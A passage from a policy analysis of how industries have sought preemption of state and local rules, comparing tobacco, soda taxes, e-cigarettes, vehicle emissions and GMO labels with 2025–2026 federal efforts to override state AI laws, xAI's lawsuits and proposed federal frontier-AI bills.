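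More recently, Massachusetts voters approved bargaining rights for drivers in November 2024, and in May 2026 the state certified the country's first ride-hailing union, according to the law firm Jackson Lewis. California has a similar law. Illinois became the third such state in 2026, opening bargaining to about 100,000 drivers, according to CHRO Association's *Platform Worker Unionization Gains Ground in the States* (2026). Under these laws drivers remain independent contractors, the status that mattered most to the companies.

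Collier and colleagues (2018), in *Disrupting Regulation, Regulating Disruption*, call the early outcome "challenger capture" because Uber first disregarded the old rules and then largely got its way on the new ones. That seems right for the terms of regulation. Early growth and preemption together made some options, such as regulating the companies as taxis or their drivers as employees, much harder to choose, though not impossible.

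The companies have since turned to Congress. In May 2026 a House Republican added an amendment to a large transport bill that would limit when ride-hailing firms are liable for harm their drivers cause. Short (2026) reported in *Uber and Lyft Want Congress to Let Them Off the Hook* that both companies were lobbying for it. Wilson (2026) reported in *Federal Measure Could Undermine State Rideshare Safety Laws* that more than 275 state lawmakers asked for its removal, mainly because it would make suing harder for victims of sexual assault, and that it would also preempt state law in Colorado.

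### Taxes on sugary drinks

Soft drinks were an old product when cities began to tax them, so preemption could be early only relative to the taxes. Between 2014 and 2017 the Navajo Nation and seven cities, including Berkeley, Philadelphia and Seattle, passed taxes on sugary drinks. The drinks industry responded by asking states to ban such taxes. In *State Preemption* (2021), Crosbie, Pomeranz and colleagues studied eight states where the industry sought a ban and found that it used the same four methods as the tobacco companies. Arizona, California, Michigan and Washington passed bans, while Illinois, New Mexico, Oregon and Pennsylvania did not.

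Speed seems to have helped bills pass. The three successful bills took an average of 29 days from introduction to taking effect, while the three that failed in legislatures lasted an average of 334 days. The difference is probably exaggerated, since Crosbie and colleagues left out failed attempts that lasted less than six months. But health groups in Arizona and Michigan had no time to organise, and neither state had a local drinks tax when its ban passed.

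California took five days to ban new local taxes on drinks until 2031. The drinks industry had paid to collect signatures for a ballot measure that would have required a two-thirds vote for every new local tax, including taxes for libraries and public safety. A week before the deadline for registering the measure, the industry's lobbyists offered to withdraw it if legislators passed the ban. Legislators who opposed the ban voted for it to avoid the measure. Pomeranz and Silver (2020), in *State Legislative Strategies to Pass, Enhance, and Obscure Preemption*, found that the ban was added to an existing budget bill only three weekdays before it passed.

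Washington's ban came from a ballot measure that supporters presented as protecting "affordable groceries". The industry outspent health groups there 178 to 1. Oregon's voters rejected a similar measure after health groups received a $2.1 million private donation.

Crosbie and colleagues estimate that the industry spent at least $50 million on the eight campaigns. Their itemised figures reach that total only if they include about $17 million from the campaign for Arizona's Proposition 126, a realtor-backed measure on taxing services. Without this money, the total is about $33 million. Arizona had banned local drinks taxes months before the vote on Proposition 126.

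No local government passed a drinks tax between the end of 2017 and the study's publication in 2021. Crosbie and colleagues attribute this to preemption, but bans in four states cannot explain why cities in the other 46 also stopped. Cook County, Illinois, had repealed its tax for reasons unrelated to preemption, which may have discouraged others. The direct effect of preemption is clearest in California, where Santa Cruz, Davis and Marin County dropped planned ballot measures after the state's ban.

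The California ban penalised cities that broke it, but in 2023 an appeal court relied on home rule to protect charter cities from the penalty. Santa Cruz then tried again, and its voters approved a soda tax in November 2024. Grocery and drinks companies sued, arguing that the tax was meant to discourage consumption and that the cost of groceries was a statewide matter, according to BeverageDaily's *California's soda tax war reaches crucial battle in Santa Cruz* (2025).

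On 29 June 2026 a trial judge upheld Santa Cruz's tax on sugar-sweetened beverages and ruled that state law does not stop charter cities from passing one, according to ChangeLab Solutions' *A Victory for Local Voters and SSB Taxes* (2026). The City of Santa Cruz's *Court Rules in Favor of Santa Cruz SSB Tax* (2026) reported that the city expected an appeal but kept collecting the tax.

According to Fortune, no state has replaced its cities' taxes with a state tax, so these bans left nothing in their place. Yet six years of preemption did not make a drinks tax noticeably harder to impose in Santa Cruz. People were already used to buying soft drinks in 2018, and the delay did little to strengthen the habit. It still mattered for anyone whose health a tax would have improved, and for researchers who could have compared more cities.

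### E-cigarettes

E-cigarettes went on sale in the United States in about 2007. The FDA first tried to regulate them as drug-delivery devices, but in 2010 a federal appeals court ruled that they were tobacco products unless sellers made medical claims. The agency then needed a new rule to bring them under the 2009 tobacco law, and did not finish it until 2016. E-cigarettes therefore spread for about nine years with almost no federal control.

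Congress had not stopped states and cities from restricting sales or use in the meantime. By April 2019, 13 states and 841 municipalities had banned e-cigarettes in places that were already smoke-free, according to *Public Health Policies on E-Cigarettes*. That June, San Francisco became the first American city to ban e-cigarette sales, although Juul, which had about 70% of the market, was based there.

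Some states did preempt local rules. In April 2018 Hawaii's legislators added a ban on local regulation of tobacco and e-cigarette sales to a bill on kidney disease and dialysis centres, and passed the bill two weekdays later, as Pomeranz and Silver describe. Chakraborty and colleagues found that only one Hawaiian locality had passed a law regulating these sales before then. But such preemption applied in only part of the country, and the lack of a federal rule was probably the larger cause of delay.

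The share of middle and high school students who used e-cigarettes reached 20.0% in 2019, according to federal survey data charted by ALCS (2026), part of the tobacco company Altria. Use was this high three years after the FDA gained authority over e-cigarettes because the agency had let products already on sale stay on the market and postponed their review. The share fell to 5.2% in 2025, according to the FDA. About 1.4 million students still used e-cigarettes, and the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids notes that the decline from 2024 to 2025 was not significant.

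The decline began around the time Congress raised the minimum age for buying tobacco to 21 in December 2019, the FDA soon after restricted some flavours, and schools closed in the pandemic. The survey cannot separate the effects of these events. But it shows that heavy use among young people was reversible, even though nicotine is addictive and the main federal controls came more than a decade after the product appeared.

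Enforcement is weaker than the rules. E-cigarette companies had to apply for FDA permission by September 2020 to keep their products on the market, and in 2025 the Supreme Court sided with the agency over its refusal to authorise some flavoured liquids. By the end of that year the FDA had authorised e-cigarettes only in tobacco and menthol flavours. Yet young users chose fruit flavours most often in the 2025 survey, so many of them were using products that nobody could legally sell. Entrenchment here shows more in the supply of illegal products, which the agency has struggled to remove, than in the law.

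### Vehicle emissions

Cars had been entrenched for decades when California set the first American limits on their emissions in the early 1960s, in response to smog over Los Angeles. Fu and Phillips-Robins write that manufacturers opposed these limits and, once they had passed, argued that California was a special case and nobody else needed to act. The manufacturers asked for national standards only when New York, Pennsylvania and other states began to consider their own rules. Congress authorized federal standards in 1965 and preempted state standards in 1967, with an exception for California.

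This ceiling had an exception for California, which can ask the federal government to waive preemption for a stricter standard. Since 1977, other states have been able to copy the standards California adopts. One state could therefore keep experimenting, and early preemption did not stop standards from becoming much stricter.

California's exception has been less secure than the federal ceiling because waivers depend on the federal government, and recent administrations have disagreed about them. The first Trump administration withdrew California's authority over greenhouse gases and electric-car sales in 2019, and the Biden administration restored it in 2022. In June 2025 President Trump signed three resolutions of Congress that cancelled newer waivers, including one for a rule that would have ended sales of new petrol-only cars by 2035. The Senate had passed the resolutions even though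 its parliamentarian advised that the law behind them did not cover waivers. California and ten other states sued the day Trump signed the resolutions, and California still lacked those waivers at the start of 2026.

The 1967 arrangement therefore worked for more than half a century, partly because Congress tolerated one state having its own standards. When Congress stopped tolerating this, the preemption clause remained, and other states could no longer copy the cancelled standards.

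### Labels on genetically modified food

In 2014 Vermont passed a law requiring labels on genetically modified food. It took effect in July 2016, and within a month President Obama signed a federal law that barred such state requirements and replaced them with a far weaker national standard. Manufacturers may now disclose genetically modified ingredients in words, with a symbol, or through a code that shoppers scan with a phone.

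No other state had a labelling law in force at the time. But Connecticut and Maine had passed laws that would take effect if enough other states followed, and about half the states had bills or ballot measures pending. Fu and Phillips-Robins conclude that the food industry was worried more about the content of Vermont's rule and the chance that it would spread than about one state acting alone.

Early preemption did little damage here because the stakes were lower. Experts broadly agreed that genetically modified food carried no extra risk, and many thought prominent labels would confuse shoppers. People who objected to the technology for other reasons did lose useful information. But Congress could still require a clearer label later at a modest cost, however common the ingredients became. By 2016, more than 90% of American maize and soya already came from genetically modified seed.

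### When Congress has preempted

Fu and Phillips-Robins draw lessons from these two cases and others, including aviation, drugs and nuclear power. Congress, they find, has usually preempted state laws on new technologies for one of three reasons: to keep conflicting rules from splitting a national industry, to stop one state from setting policy for the rest, or to use expertise that states lack. Congress has rarely overridden the states on an entire subject, and it has often revised the division of power later. In drug and device regulation, for example, federal authority grew over decades, and express preemption clauses did not appear until 1966 and 1976.

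Congress has also usually supplied a federal rule when it took power from the states, although the internet tax moratorium was an exception. California's ban on drinks taxes, by contrast, came with no replacement. A federal replacement can still be weak, as were the 1965 cigarette warning and the rule that replaced Vermont's labels, so its content matters more than its existence.

Nutrition labelling shows how preemption can lead to a stronger replacement for state laws. In the late 1980s many states were considering labelling bills, and food manufacturers asked Congress to preempt them. The first Bush administration doubted that preemption was necessary, and state officials feared weak federal rules and distant enforcement. The administration supported preemption after legislators wrote tough rules that states could enforce but not change. Supporters of regulation were able to bargain because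 manufacturers feared many state laws more than one strict federal law.

Fu and Phillips-Robins advise Congress to act after state laws begin to conflict but before they become hard to change, and they base this advice on a handful of cases. The choice of cases matters, because studying laws that Congress passed reveals little about the times it should have acted and did not. Still, it is plausible that conflicting state laws give companies a reason to support a federal standard. Car makers had no interest in a federal emissions standard while only California had one. If Congress had barred state limits in 1960 and promised to write its own later, the manufacturers would have had little reason to help it keep that promise.

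## Attempts to block state AI laws, 2025 to 2026

Congress usually supplied a federal rule when it took power over an industry from the states, but the first attempts to block state AI laws included none. Their supporters wanted states to stop regulating AI immediately and Congress to settle national policy later. Congress rejected these attempts twice in 2025, and the Trump administration has since pursued the same goal through lawsuits, conditions on federal money and pressure on state legislators.

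### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a clause that barred states and localities from enforcing laws regulating AI for ten years, with a narrow exemption for criminal laws. *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez 2025), a Center for American Progress report, notes that ten years earlier neither large language models nor the transformer, the design on which they run, existed. A freeze that began in 2015 would have kept states from responding to chatbots and deepfakes until 2025.

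Republican leaders chose a budget bill because of the Senate's voting rules. Most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, and Republicans held 53 seats. A budget reconciliation bill needs only a simple majority, but its provisions have to concern federal spending or revenue, and an official called the parliamentarian advises which ones qualify. A ban on state laws does not obviously qualify, so Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who led the effort in the Senate, connected it to BEAD (Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment), a federal broadband grant programme.

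Cruz's first version mentioned the grants but would have applied to every state, whether or not it took the money. After the parliamentarian raised concerns, Cruz tied the ban more closely to the funding. The budget bill added $500 million to BEAD, but Alvarez argues that the revised text probably tied the ban to the whole $42.5 billion programme. A state that kept its AI laws could have lost money it was already counting on for rural internet connections.

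The ban covered laws that "limit", "restrict" or "regulate" AI and spared laws that "facilitate" it. Many laws do both, such as one that allows driverless taxis but requires them to have a safety permit. Private companies could have sued to enforce the ban, so courts would have had to sort such laws one at a time. The Senate text also dropped the House's exemption for criminal laws. Utah had recently extended its definition of child sexual abuse material to AI-generated images, and Alvarez thinks the Senate version could have blocked that law.

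Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, then agreed to a compromise with Cruz that cut the freeze to five years. It exempted state laws on child safety and the use of people's voices and likenesses, provided they did not unduly burden AI. Blackburn soon abandoned the deal, warning that it could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". She said Congress should pass its own child-safety and privacy laws before it blocked state laws. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

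The vote count exaggerates the opposition, since Cruz also voted to strike the provision once it was certain to lose. Alvarez, who opposes preemption, attributes the defeat to drafting flaws and the reconciliation rules rather than to a nearly unanimous belief that states should regulate AI. But the provision was hard to draft partly because of its purpose. People use AI in elections, courtrooms, hiring and medicine, so a clause that blocks every state rule on AI will also block some popular ones, such as Minnesota's and Texas's limits on political deepfakes before an election.

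### The defence bill

Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republican lawmakers were circulating new preemption language by November. House leaders considered adding it to the defence bill, which Congress passes every year and few members want to vote against. President Trump supported the idea on social media on 18 November, arguing that state overregulation threatened the growth from AI investment.

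A coalition of technology companies lobbied for the clause with the backing of David Sacks, the White House's AI chief. On 2 December Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said that the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for it but that Republicans were looking at other places, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025).

A defence bill needs 60 votes in the Senate, so supporters could not pass the clause without Democrats, who had little reason to accept a freeze on state AI laws with nothing in return. Since June 2026, the leading proposals in Congress have paired preemption with federal rules. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described one such draft that month.

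### The executive order

On 11 December 2025, nine days after Scalise's remark, Trump signed Executive Order 14365. An executive order instructs federal agencies and cannot repeal a state law. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), wrote that week that the president "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws". Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) covers EPIC's objections to each federal move over the following year.

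The order told the attorney general to form an AI Litigation Task Force, whose "sole responsibility" would be to challenge state AI laws. It told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws, including any that make AI models "alter their truthful outputs" or force companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, according to Route Fifty's *Trump signs order targeting 'cumbersome' state AI regulation* (2025). States with onerous laws would lose part of their broadband money. The order named Colorado's law as an example, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025).

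Pam Bondi, then attorney general, launched the task force on 9 January 2026. According to JD Supra's *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown*, an internal memo told it to argue that state laws interfere with interstate commerce or conflict with federal law, or to use any other theory the attorney general thought suitable.

Challenges to state AI laws under either the interstate commerce theory or the conflict theory are hard to win without a new federal statute. Courts read Congress's power over interstate commerce as barring states from burdening that commerce too heavily. But in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though farmers in other states bore most of the cost. The conflict theory requires a federal rule that the state law conflicts with, and Congress has passed no general AI law.

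The Commerce Department's list, its broadband conditions and a statement from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) were due on 11 March 2026. More than a month later, Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) found that none of them had been finished or announced.

On 1 July the FTC finally voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on its proposed statement, which is meant to establish the missing conflict between federal and state law. Federal law already forbids companies to deceive consumers. The FTC argues that if a state makes a developer alter accurate output, the altered output is deceptive, so the developer cannot obey both laws and the state law must give way. Under the proposal, a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted" to the extent of any such conflict.

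EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. The deception argument also fits Colorado's original law poorly. That law required care to prevent discrimination in decisions such as hiring, where an AI system typically scores or ranks people. These scores are predictions, and it is hard to call an adjusted prediction a lie. A policy statement also does not bind courts, though it could make a state's lawyers more cautious.

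### Broadband money and pressure on states

The funding condition involved the most money. States and territories plan to spend $18.2 billion of BEAD programme funds on building networks, leaving an estimated $22.5 billion, according to Stateside's *Broadband Funding Advances, Digital Equity Returns*. That is an average of about $400 million for each of the 56 states and territories, including Washington, D.C. The order targeted these leftover funds, not the construction money.

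The Commerce Department has not explained how it will apply the condition. In early September 2026, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (Neenan, 2026) reported that NTIA, the responsible agency, did not expect to issue further guidance soon. *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (Keith, 2026) found that states were still waiting at the end of the month. About 160 state legislators from both parties had asked for the money to be released, according to the trade site Telecompetitor.

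A state that lost its share of BEAD money would have a good case in court, because Congress decides what conditions to attach to federal grants, and the 2021 law that created BEAD does not mention state AI policy. But even an unenforced condition can deter legislators from passing an AI bill, because they cannot tell how much money their state might lose.

Axios reported that the White House was also calling legislators in Republican states to ask them to change AI bills it disliked. One target was a transparency bill in Utah sponsored by Doug Fiefia, a Republican. Such calls leave little public record, so the number of bills they changed or stopped is unknown.

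On 20 March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework asking Congress to replace burdensome state laws with a "minimally burdensome national standard". States would keep their general consumer and criminal laws, their control over zoning and their rules for their own use of AI. The framework recommended some protections, especially for children, but opposed creating a new federal body to regulate AI. EPIC called it "light on protection", and Axios noted that the four-page document was closer to a list of priorities than a plan. The administration had moved from proposing no federal rule to proposing a limited one, but it left most of the standard's content for Congress to write.

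### xAI's three lawsuits

The main court challenges have come from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which makes the Grok chatbot. It has sued three states.

| State law | Main grounds | Rulings so far | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado: care against algorithmic discrimination | Free speech, commerce, due process, equal protection | Enforcement paused by agreement, 27 April 2026 | No injunction motion on the docket at 16 November 2026 |
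| California: public summaries of training data | Mainly free speech | Injunction denied, March 2026 | Appeal argued 18 November; no decision by 28 November |
| Minnesota: ban on AI "nudification" tools | Free speech | Injunction denied, 4 September 2026 | xAI appealed the same day |

Colorado's law, passed in 2024, required companies to take reasonable care that AI systems did not discriminate in areas such as employment, housing and health care. It exempted efforts to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". xAI sued on 9 April 2026, before the law took effect. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, the company argued that the law forces developers to replace objective truth-seeking with the state's views on race, and that the exemption writes discrimination into law.

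The federal government joined the case fifteen days later, the first time it had intervened against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The Civil Rights Act of 1964 gives it an unconditional right to join equal-protection cases that the attorney general certifies as important, so xAI's equal-protection claim allowed it to intervene.

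The Justice Department alleges that the law violates equal protection by requiring companies to prevent unintentional differences in outcome between groups and by exempting discrimination meant to advance diversity. The second objection seems stronger. The first would also cast doubt on long-standing federal employment law, which restricts hiring tests that screen out one group more than another without a business reason.

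No judge has ruled on these arguments, because Colorado agreed to wait. The court's order of 27 April bars the state from ever punishing violations that occur up to 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction. xAI need not make that request until 28 days after Colorado finishes writing rules under the law, so the state's own timetable determines when the pause can end. Colorado has in effect accepted a small moratorium with no fixed end, which also covers any replacement law passed in the same legislative session.

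Colorado then rewrote the law. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Colorado Attorney General. The new law drops the requirements for detailed impact assessments and disclosures to the attorney general, and mainly requires companies to tell people when AI helps make important decisions about them, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked*. Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that the state had scheduled a hearing on the new rules for 26 October.

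The governor's working group published a narrower proposal on 17 March, three weeks before xAI sued, so the lawsuit cannot have started the rewrite. Federal pressure began earlier, and Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026) lists it as one cause of the effort to replace the law. Doubts within Colorado were another cause. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* describes the attorney general, Phil Weiser, as already sceptical of the law he had to defend. Federal pressure probably hastened a retreat that some of the state's leaders wanted anyway.

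California and Minnesota have so far successfully defended their laws. California requires developers to publish high-level summaries of the data they used to train their models. A judge refused xAI's request to block the law, finding that the company had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026).

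xAI argues, among other things, that the law regulates speech by its content because it exempts systems built for security and defence. The Institute for Law & AI considers this argument weak, since exemptions based on a system's purpose do not obviously favour one viewpoint. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta*, which supports the law, asks the appeal court to apply a relaxed First Amendment test to rules that require accurate information about commercial products. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) found no published decision ten days after the court heard the appeal.

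The choice of test matters beyond this one law because many state AI rules require disclosure. The Ninth Circuit, which is hearing the appeal, covers nine western states, and a strict test would make such rules vulnerable in all of them.

In the spring of 2026, Minnesota banned tools that turn a picture of a person into a realistic nude image, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. The law took effect on 1 August. xAI sued on 27 July. The judge refused an emergency order because xAI had waited nearly three months, and later refused a longer injunction on similar grounds, finding that the balance of harms tipped "steeply" towards the state, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. He did not decide whether the law violates free speech. The law may be vulnerable on that question, since Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026), though critical of the company, also argues that it covers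 more than the apps it was meant to ban.

### Supporters, opponents and money

Large AI companies and their trade associations asked for preemption in public submissions to the White House in 2025, then lobbied for the moratorium. Some smaller firms supported it because they feared the cost of complying with many state laws. Alvarez accepts that this fear may be partly justified but argues that the largest companies would gain at least as much, since they could afford to comply but would prefer not to.

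Meta reported spending about $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025, but that total covers every subject, and the reports do not show how much went to preemption. Election money is easier to connect to preemption. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, helped launch Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections), with more than $100 million in commitments. It supports candidates who favour light national rules over state ones. In February 2026 Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who want stronger AI safeguards.

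Anthropic had also opposed the moratorium. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in the *New York Times* in June 2025 that ten years was far too long for a technology changing so fast, and proposed a federal transparency standard instead.

State officials of both parties objected as well. Forty attorneys general wrote to Congress against the moratorium in May 2025, and 260 state legislators from all fifty states did so in June. Seventeen Republican governors objected a few days before the Senate vote. Republican senators could not dismiss complaints from their own governors as easily as those from privacy groups.

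The best-known estimate of the moratorium's value came from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta. It calculated that a ten-year freeze would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. About $39 billion of this was savings on government purchases, and the other $561 billion was extra tax revenue, assuming that businesses would adopt AI faster without state rules and that the economy would grow more as a result.

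The $561 billion figure estimates extra federal tax revenue, not what a patchwork of state laws costs companies in compliance. Federal taxes take about 17% of national income, so that revenue implies about $3.3 trillion in extra output over the period. The estimate depends almost entirely on how much state laws slow AI adoption, and there was little evidence about that in 2025 because few of the laws had taken effect. If they slowed it by a tenth as much as the estimate assumes, the tax gain would be about $56 billion. The estimate also covers only the federal budget, so it leaves out any harm that state laws would have prevented.

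### How the tactics compare with tobacco's

AI companies and their allies have used most of the tobacco industry's methods, along with a condition on public money like the one tobacco's opponents faced in Colorado.

| Method | Tobacco | AI, 2025 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption inside another bill | Clauses in state bills on cigarette sales to minors | The 2025 budget bill; the attempt on the defence bill |
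| Lawsuits | Challenges to local ordinances, often with industry money behind local plaintiffs | xAI's three suits in its own name, one joined by the Justice Department |
| Conditions on money | Colorado towns that taxed or licensed cigarette sellers lost state revenue | Broadband funds denied to states with "onerous" laws, not yet enforced |
| Lobbying | Private meetings and an undisclosed inaugural account | Public submissions, reported lobbying and super PACs |
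| Front groups | Retailer and restaurant coalitions with hidden sponsors | Trade associations and political groups, mostly with known backers |

The closest parallel with tobacco is the tactic of putting preemption into a bill that legislators feel obliged to pass. But tobacco preemption clauses often went unnoticed or were attached to health measures that opponents of preemption wanted. The AI moratorium was in the national news for weeks, and the budget bill contained no new AI protections that would have given the moratorium's opponents a reason to compromise.

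The tobacco and AI lawsuits are similar in form but rest on different law. Plaintiffs who challenged smoking ordinances won mainly on preemption and never on equal protection. xAI has no federal AI statute to invoke, so it relies on constitutional claims, including equal protection. If Congress passed a preemption clause, AI companies could use the kind of argument that worked best against smoking ordinances.

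Colorado, like Puyallup, retreated before any court had ruled. It could better afford a legal defence than the small town could, but it faced the federal government as well as a company.

AI companies lobby mostly under their own names, perhaps because those names do not yet hurt their cause as Philip Morris's did. They also disagree with each other more than tobacco manufacturers did. The manufacturers worked together through the Tobacco Institute, and no large cigarette maker campaigned for stricter local rules, whereas Anthropic has paid to support AI safeguards.

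AI executives' private views are mostly unknown because there is no archive comparable to the tobacco files. Alvarez points out that technology companies opposed federal privacy bills that would have given them a more uniform law, which indirectly suggests that they want weak rules more than uniform ones. But those bills would also have imposed new duties and left some state laws standing, so a company that sincerely wanted uniformity could still have opposed them. The Mississippi plan, in which the Tobacco Institute proposed a state smoking law mainly for its preemption clause, is much stronger evidence of motive than anything now public about AI.

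Cities had almost no legal defence when state legislatures preempted their tobacco ordinances, whereas states can challenge Congress under *Murphy* and press their case through their senators. But a federal freeze would reach every state at once. Even at the peak of tobacco preemption, about 19 states had none, and their cities kept passing ordinances that other places could copy.

AI also brings benefits that cigarettes do not. A smoking ordinance could drive away some of a bar's customers, but it did not take anything useful away from the public. A badly written AI law could delay a tool that helps doctors find disease or lets a small firm do work it could not otherwise afford. The tobacco industry's forecasts of economic damage were mostly wrong, and Philip Morris knew it. The AI industry's forecasts are just as self-interested, but the damage they describe could be real.

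## Federal AI bills that offer rules in exchange for preemption

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had backed the 2025 moratorium, spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a preemption bill, according to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), an article by a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI. He eventually persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, who accepted preemption in return for federal rules on developers. She wrote that she supported the bill because of the hacking ability of Mythos, a model Anthropic had announced in April.

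### A three-year freeze on rules for model development

On 4 June the two released a discussion draft to gather comments before introducing a bill. The preemption clause in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would stop states and localities from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". Development means what a developer does before releasing a model, including setting training goals, training the model, and testing whether it is safe enough to release. The clause would lapse after three years unless Congress renewed it.

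In return, the draft would put duties on frontier developers, defined as companies with more than $50 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They would publish a report with each new model and tell the government about serious safety incidents within 15 days. Those with more than $500 million in revenue would also publish a framework explaining how they limit catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage. An independent auditor, licensed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Commerce Department, would check their work every six months.

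The freeze is much broader than the duties. It covers any AI model, and anyone who fine-tunes an existing model counts as a developer. A hospital software firm that adapts a small model would be exempt from state rules on how it does so and would owe none of the frontier duties. This gap may revive the dispute over whether *Murphy* allows preemption without an accompanying federal rule.

The savings clause protects generally applicable laws, common-law remedies and rules on what happens after a model is released. But the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that many state laws do not neatly separate development from release. A rule about how companies offer chatbots to the public would probably survive, but that is much less certain if companies can obey it only by retraining the model.

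Bullock expects courts to look at what a state law does as well as how it is worded. In the 2012 slaughterhouse case, the Supreme Court treated California's ban on selling certain meat as a command to slaughterhouses. By the same reasoning, a state could not save a rule on training from preemption by presenting it as a condition of sale. This is a forecast, because no existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating". The phrase is narrower than "relating to", used in some federal statutes, but broader than "expressly regulates", used in the federal law on junk email.

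### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill on 23 July, H.R. 9925, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits related to that risk, and incident reporting. States would keep their general laws, their rules on how people use AI, their protections for minors and their control over government purchases of AI.

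The sponsors designed the clause to displace California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). All three laws require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. But the clause uses the word "new", and a state could argue that obligations already in force are not new. If a court agreed, the clause would work partly as a grandfather clause.

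The federal duties are stronger than in June. Companies would have 72 hours to report an incident, as New York and Illinois already require, and the largest would need licensed assessors to judge whether their safety measures are adequate. The Secretary of Commerce could halt a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed with a new finding. Breaking an order could cost a company $10 million a day.

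Parts of the preemption clause still reach beyond catastrophic risk. The part on incident reporting covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", including a "material failure of a safety mitigation". It might preempt a state law requiring makers of diagnostic software to report dangerous errors. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation raised a similar concern about laws protecting patients and consumers.

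The June draft expressly preserved common-law remedies, but the July bill protects only "generally applicable" laws and requirements. Negligence law is generally applicable, so most suits should survive. But the clause also bars any "other requirement" that imposes new obligations, and the lead opinion in *Cipollone* treated a duty enforced through damages as a state requirement. A developer sued for failing to warn about a catastrophic risk would probably argue that the bill preempts the claim for that reason.

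### The Senate talks and the autumn proposals

Republican senators John Thune, the majority leader, and Ted Cruz were negotiating an AI bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) cites a September Reuters report of the terms, based on two Senate aides and two other sources. Developers of the most advanced models would owe a duty of care to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block a release, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws, but nobody had published its text, so it was unknown how many. The negotiators still disagreed about who would run the safety tests.

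| Feature | June draft | FRONTIER Act | Senate draft, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal duty | Safety frameworks, model reports, incident reports within 15 days, licensed audits | Similar duties, incident reports within 72 hours, licensed assessments for the largest firms, emergency orders | Duty of care; power to block a release |
| State laws displaced | Any law specifically regulating development of an AI model | Developers' duties on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | State AI laws, extent unknown |
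| Start of preemption | Enactment | Enactment | Unknown |
| End of preemption | Three years, with the main federal duties | None | Unknown |
| Savings clause | General laws, common-law remedies, rules on released models | General laws, rules on use, protection of minors, state purchasing | Unknown |
| Enforcer | US attorney general and state attorneys general who opt in | The same; only the federal government for emergency orders | Unknown |

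Anthropic's own draft, which leaked in October, made a similar trade. In November Trahan made a new proposal, and Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy made another. Both would set floors, letting states keep stronger laws. This was a marked change for Trahan, who had accepted ceilings in June and July.

### One California law under two bills

xAI is fighting California's AB 2013, a law on training-data summaries, in the Ninth Circuit. Whether a federal bill would preempt that law depends heavily on the wording of the bill's preemption clause.

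AB 2013 would probably be preempted under the June draft. The draft's definition of development includes training, and AB 2013 is not a general law because it applies only to AI developers. Trahan's office listed it among the laws the draft would displace, Roll Call reported, and Bullock agrees. California could reasonably reply that the law requires companies to describe their data, not to train differently, and that the definition of development does not mention publishing anything. The state could also argue that the duty applies to releasing a model, which the savings clause leaves to the states. But a court would know that one of the draft's two main sponsors had expected it to displace the law.

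The federal model report would cover matters such as a model's release date, languages, intended uses and risk assessments, but not its training data, so nothing would replace the state requirement to disclose that data. Under the June draft, xAI could challenge the requirement by citing the federal statute and would not need its free-speech argument.

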